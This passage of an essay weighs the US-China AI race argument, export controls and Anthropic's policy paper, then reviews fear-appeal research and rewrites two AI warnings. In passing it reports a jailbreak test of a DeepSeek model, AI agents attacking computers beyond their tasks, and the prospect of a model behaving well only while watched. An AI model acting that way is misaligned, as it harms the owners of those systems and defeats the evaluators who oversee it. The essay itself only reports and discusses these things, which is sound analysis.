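China's published plans do not describe such a race. Its main strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and, according to Transformer, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, says the plan is to get AI into 70% of industry within four or five years. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state attempt at AGI.

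There is some evidence that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American rivals. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". China could also have a secret programme that its published plans would not reveal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) qualify their claim that China is not obviously racing with the words "at any rate in public".

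Beijing clearly wants to be strong in AI, but the claim that it is rushing to build superintelligence looks like a projection of American ambitions. This weakens the race warning less than critics sometimes suggest, because Chinese companies could reach AGI without a state plan, and the government could change its priorities once it saw what the technology did. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead, says the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line.

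### Would regulation cost America its lead?

Graylin says China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe, and he infers that rules haven't slowed it much. He says its regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release and that developers are liable for harm to society. But the checks cover political messaging as well as safety, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests made through a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese rules may be easy to follow partly because they don't demand much safety.

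How much of its lead America would lose depends on the rule. If China is eight months behind and keeps up its pace, a safety test that delays American companies by a month would leave them seven months ahead, while a year's halt would put China four months ahead. But China might not keep up its pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that Chinese progress is partly homegrown and partly derived from America, for example through smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation was becoming more sophisticated. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, though nobody has a good estimate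 of how much this would slow them.

The claim that regulation helps China is too broad. Export controls on advanced chips are a form of regulation, and they cost American chipmakers sales, but they have arguably done more than any other American policy to hold China back.

### What would a Chinese lead do?

Anthropic makes the best case for fearing a Chinese win. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to repress ethnic minorities. China's armed forces have deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Communist Party could have been the first to use it for hacking.

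Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, disputes this case in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to change economies and armies. Electricity took decades, and its military effects came mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also argues that China is slow to adopt some technologies, citing its businesses' use of cloud computing at half the American rate. He considers it a big leap to conclude that Chinese parity in AI would lead to entrenched repression around the world.

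Ding acknowledges that AI could spread faster if it improves itself, but one of his readers complained that he doesn't take this seriously enough. Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development makes that complaint stronger than it was in May. However, much of the harm that Anthropic describes doesn't depend on which country leads. Chinese police, for example, can use facial recognition without having the world's best language model.

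A lead of a few months matters most in cybersecurity, because whoever gets a new model first can use it to repair flaws or exploit them. Early access to Mythos let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ding concedes the Mythos example has some validity, because Chinese rules may oblige companies to tell the state about flaws they find.

The more extreme fear is that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world for good. That would happen only if the leader's advantage were both decisive and immediate. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, this is doubtful because a rival close behind would soon have the same technology, as happened with the atomic bomb. The same argument applies equally to promises of permanent American dominance.

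### The same fear, opposite policies

Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips because chips are what its AI companies most lack. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. David Sacks and Nvidia also want America to beat China, but conclude that it should sell China chips. Sacks defines victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and would rather have Chinese AI depend on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided". The Trump administration has partly adopted this approach by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

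Both sides of this dispute appeal to fear of China, so that fear can't settle it. They disagree about what winning means, and about whether export controls slow Chinese AI more than they encourage Chinese chipmaking. Both also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the companies that would use them.

The recent evidence mostly favours controls in the short run. Chinese executives complain of a shortage of computing power. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, Graylin describes a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a very large model entirely on Huawei chips, and reckons it was only a few months behind American ones. Ding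 worries that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, controls will have delayed China only briefly and given it a strong reason to build an independent chip industry.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder (2026) noted. In the paper's first scenario, America tightens chip controls, curbs distillation and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, America fails to act and China catches up. Ding accuses Anthropic of presenting a false dilemma and of exploiting a sense of emergency by insisting that the decision must be made soon. He notes that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027.

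The paper handles evidence better than most warnings about the race. It acknowledges that estimates of the gap are uncertain, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. However, its introduction is more alarming than its analysis. It describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the detailed version of the same scenario, their models are still "only a few months behind", about where they are now. The frightening scenario is therefore largely a continuation of the present gap, with China adopting AI faster and spying more effectively.

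The paper's two scenarios also leave out the possibility that America keeps its lead but an AI company loses control of its own system, and the possibility that the two governments agree to limits. Ding adds that tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on safety, which the paper doesn't mention. He thinks the controls may still be worthwhile, but that Anthropic should admit this drawback.

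Critics see hypocrisy in a company that warns about both extinction and China. The two positions can fit together, because a larger lead gives the leader time to slow down and work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of its lead in this way. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first, China would accept America's terms, and Washington would use the lead to work on safety.

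### Do doomers serve Beijing?

Nathan Leamer, who runs a group called Build American AI, calls the AI doomer movement "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing" in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He points out that Chinese state media publish stories in English about how much electricity American data centres use, and that Bernie Sanders shared a stage with two Chinese academics to discuss the existential threat of AI. Sanders has also proposed a law that would freeze the building of large data centres.

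If Chinese state media repeat an argument, that may show that Beijing finds it useful, but not that the argument is false or that Beijing invented it. By Leamer's standard, China Daily's report of a 3% gap would discredit the race warning too. He also doesn't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who dislike high electricity bills. Many who fear extinction have been tough on China. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was one of the officials whose work led to the chip controls of 2022, and Amodei still campaigns to tighten them.

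Leamer has a better argument against a moratorium on data centres, which he says "pauses American AI." According to his figures, China added generating capacity in 2025 equal to 40% of the American grid, so it could keep building while America stopped. This is a serious objection to the moratorium, but a much weaker one to safety testing, which doesn't stop anyone from building data centres.

### Can talk of a race start one?

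Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, has argued since *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh 2018) that the rhetoric of a race is itself dangerous. He says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The danger is that Chinese leaders hear Americans promise to dominate the world through AI, conclude that they must compete on those terms, and take steps that seem to prove the Americans right. Direct evidence for this is thin, but Samm Sacks recalls a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference who said that Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

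The usual reply is that restraint by one side does not bind the other, so China could carry on even if America stopped racing or stopped talking about a race. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when each argument holds. The numbers are what a country gains from each choice, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

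Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so the country should hold back only if p is above 50%. In this game Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, because talk that lowers p from 60% to 40% makes two cautious countries race. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Softer language would not change that, and only an enforceable agreement could help.

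The game the two countries are in depends largely on what they think the winner gets. If the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, racing while the other holds back is very attractive. Rendall and colleagues stress that the winner might instead lose control of what it had built, in which case racing alone is worth little. Governments that took the extinction warning seriously would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back together, although each would still want proof that the other was doing so. Whether anyone could verify limits on AI development is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with joint safety research, which could succeed even if agreements on limits fail and would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

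## What do frightening messages do, and how can a grave risk be described fairly?

Psychologists use "fear appeal" as a neutral term, and have studied fear appeals in experiments since the 1950s, mostly in messages about health. The extinction warning and the race warning are both fear appeals, so this research is relevant to how they affect people, although it was designed for simpler problems.

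### Threat and efficacy

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential model of why some fear appeals work and others fail. Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. In 1988 American health authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not feel threatened.

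If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger, or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

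On this model, some accusations of scaremongering could be a way of coping with fear. But dismissing a critic for that reason would be the genetic fallacy.

### What the experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. They compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and looked at attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They measured the difference as

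d = (average of the fear-appeal group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

The overall effect was modest, at 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for those without one. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though that comparison used only 21 samples. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

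Two years earlier, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had reached a gloomier conclusion. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, of which there were six. Threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), so Peters and colleagues advised against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

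The dispute is largely about which evidence should count. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and Tannenbaum and colleagues included all three. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination. Both sides accept that threats do little to persuade people who doubt that they can act.

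Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they were able to take it made no detectable difference.

### Why AI policy is different

A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer, but a voter who fears extinction or a Chinese victory can only try to influence governments and companies, and probably won't change the outcome alone. Health campaigns also tend to recommend actions that experts know to work, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about whether a pause or an export control would work. Bigsby and Albarracín's result therefore gives campaigners a reason to oversell their remedies.

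Witte's distinction between controlling danger and controlling fear is also hard to apply to politics. She lists angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. But in a democracy, protest may be their most direct way to reduce the danger.

The experiments on fear appeals offer little guidance for the AI debate. Only 13 of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 (almost no effect) to 0.45. Fear appeals were about twice as effective for one-off actions as for repeated ones, which suggests that they are better at getting people to sign a petition than at sustaining political pressure for years. Most of the studies recorded too little about who was speaking to show whether the speaker's identity matters, though speakers' motives are central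 to this debate.

### Experiments with extinction messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the best experiments on extinction messages, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group saw five headlines with opening sentences about AI's catastrophic risks, a second saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in the three experiments, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

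The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Bias, misinformation and lost jobs still worried them more. This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry, but it can't show what years of such headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence also leaves open whether extinction warnings shift funding or regulators' attention.

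A much smaller study looked at a longer and more persuasive message. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

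The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
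|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who choose to attend a talk about whether AI could kill everyone are not typical, so the Harvard figures don't show what most people believe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in answer to a similar question. A self-chosen audience can show that some people change their minds after hearing the case, but even that is uncertain here because there was no comparison group, people answered straight after the talk, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in people's confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but confidence can also rise when people hear a persuasive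 but mistaken argument.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise the public. Extinction came last in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The paper's explanation draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death, but Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested predictions from that theory and found no support for them. It seems more likely that extinction felt remote and that most people could not see what they could do about it. Still, the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation ten months later suggests that an extinction message can attract enormous attention when it comes with a dramatic event.

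### What the race warning does to opinion

Researchers have tested the race warning less. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly gave some of them one of three short texts: a nationalist case for staying ahead of China in AI, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. They then asked everyone about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The text about the dangers of an arms race had the clearest effect, and its readers favoured cooperation over investment. The survey predates ChatGPT and the chip controls, so it is a poor guide to current opinion, but it shows that many people do not see the two policies as alternatives.

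This is why polls can seem to support both sides. If a pollster asks only whether America should lead the world in AI, or only about safety, people can say yes without giving anything up. A question that makes them choose is more informative. Gallup asked one in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and more people might have chosen speed if it had.

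The extinction warning has the same problem, because people can agree that a danger deserves priority without thinking about it much. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

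### Does alarm do harm?

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, so the more they hear about it, the likelier it seems and the more they talk about it. Meanwhile, doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They argued that public fear there went far beyond what the evidence supported.

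Both AI warnings could spread this way. An official who hears every week that China is about to win may start to treat it as common knowledge, and someone who reads a hundred posts online about extinction may do the same with that claim. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that some cascades draw attention to dangers people had neglected.

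There is better evidence from other fields that false alarms lead to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. AI warnings may lose trust in the same way, but this is conjecture. People learn within hours whether a tornado has come, but a warning that AI *could* kill everyone may never be clearly refuted. Warnings with dates are easier to discredit. If AI has not killed anyone by 2030, many people will remember Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" but forget that Coxon only said this "could" happen.

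Frightening messages about AI could plausibly cause despair too. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that people react most defensively when strong fear is combined with little sense that they can act effectively, and many people probably feel helpless about AI. That is an inference from health research, though. Kestin and Soares, for example, did not ask their audience about hope or intentions.

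The most serious charge against doom rhetoric is that it leads to violence. People still dispute whether it was partly to blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. A single attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, or whether the attacker would have found another cause. Most people who believe that AI threatens humanity don't attack anyone. Speakers still have some responsibility for foreseeable reactions to what they say. They can avoid calling individuals murderers, and explain that violence is wrong and would not stop an industry with many companies in several countries.

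Playing down a real risk also does harm. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments reassured people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear plants in which only 11% wanted to know more about the risk of an accident, whereas 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, which the reassurance did not address. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price objects to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as "fearmongering". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it is not enough to decide what to do about it.

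### How plainly to speak

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people who fear extinction to say so plainly, even in policy meetings. He thinks that when speakers seem embarrassed by their fear, listeners learn to dismiss the danger. His evidence is mostly his own experience of such conversations. The ethical argument is stronger: people who believe that AI may kill everyone mislead their audience if they talk only about milder harms.

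Trippenbach and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They would build support for regulation by focusing on jobs and children, partly because this could also lead to measures against catastrophic risks. They suggest using vivid stories, such as suicides linked to chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". This might work, but it exploits the bias that drives availability cascades, and so comes close to manipulation. Campaigners who want rules on chatbots and children can fairly talk about those subjects, but if their real aim is to prevent extinction, they should say that as well.

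Jack Clark's "appropriate fear" is a middle position, and it fits the idea that an emotion should match its object. But people disagree about how large the risk is. Someone who puts it at 90% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could both call their fear appropriate, so the phrase means little until the speaker gives an estimate.

Critics of "technopanics" want less fear altogether. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in 2013 that inflated threats lead to bad regulation and distract people from more serious risks. There have been many false alarms about new media, such as comic books, but they are a weaker guide to AI agents that break into computers. His advice also applies to warnings about the race, since the claim that "China will win" can be as inflated as the claim that "AI will kill us".

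Speakers should not hide an alarming belief, as Soares argues, or exaggerate it, as Thierer argues. They can speak plainly without being certain. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may honestly express its authors' view, but readers should also learn that most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought extinction much less likely.

### Two warnings rewritten

To warn fairly, speakers should give a probability, or at least a range, and say whose estimate it is and what nobody knows. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and less than a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower. Speakers should also disclose what they stand to gain. They should name an action that would help, since efficacy is the best-supported element of a successful fear appeal, and admit the action's drawbacks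 and how it might fail. They have little reason to make the message as frightening as possible, because high fear worked no better than moderate fear in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis.

Take an invented but familiar sort of extinction warning: "AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, and only a complete halt can save us." A campaigner for safety laws could say instead:

> Advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from us. Nobody can calculate the chance, so estimates are personal judgements. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. This summer AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. We don't know whether developers will fix such faults before AI is strong enough to overpower us. I want the law to require independent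 tests before companies release more powerful models. Tests would catch some dangerous behaviour, though a clever model might behave well only while it is being watched. They would also delay useful products, and other countries might not require them. I work for a group that campaigns for these laws.

The race warning might begin as "If we regulate AI, China wins and freedom is finished." An investor could say:

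> China could overtake America in AI. In April, US government testers put the best Chinese model they had evaluated about eight months behind, and other estimates this year range from a few months to nine. A safety test that delayed American models by a month might shorten that lead by about a month, while a year's halt could erase it. We don't know how much power a lead of a few months gives a country, though it probably matters most in hacking. I would keep safety tests short and tighten chip export controls, which seem to be slowing Chinese companies. Short tests may miss dangerous faults. Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and may push China to make better chips of its own. My firm invests in American AI companies, which would save money under lighter rules.

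Nobody can fit all of that into ten seconds of television, but even a short warning can say what to do about the risk. "AI might kill us all, so test it before release" is shorter than the original extinction warning, and "China is only months behind, so keep safety tests short" is about as long as the original race warning.
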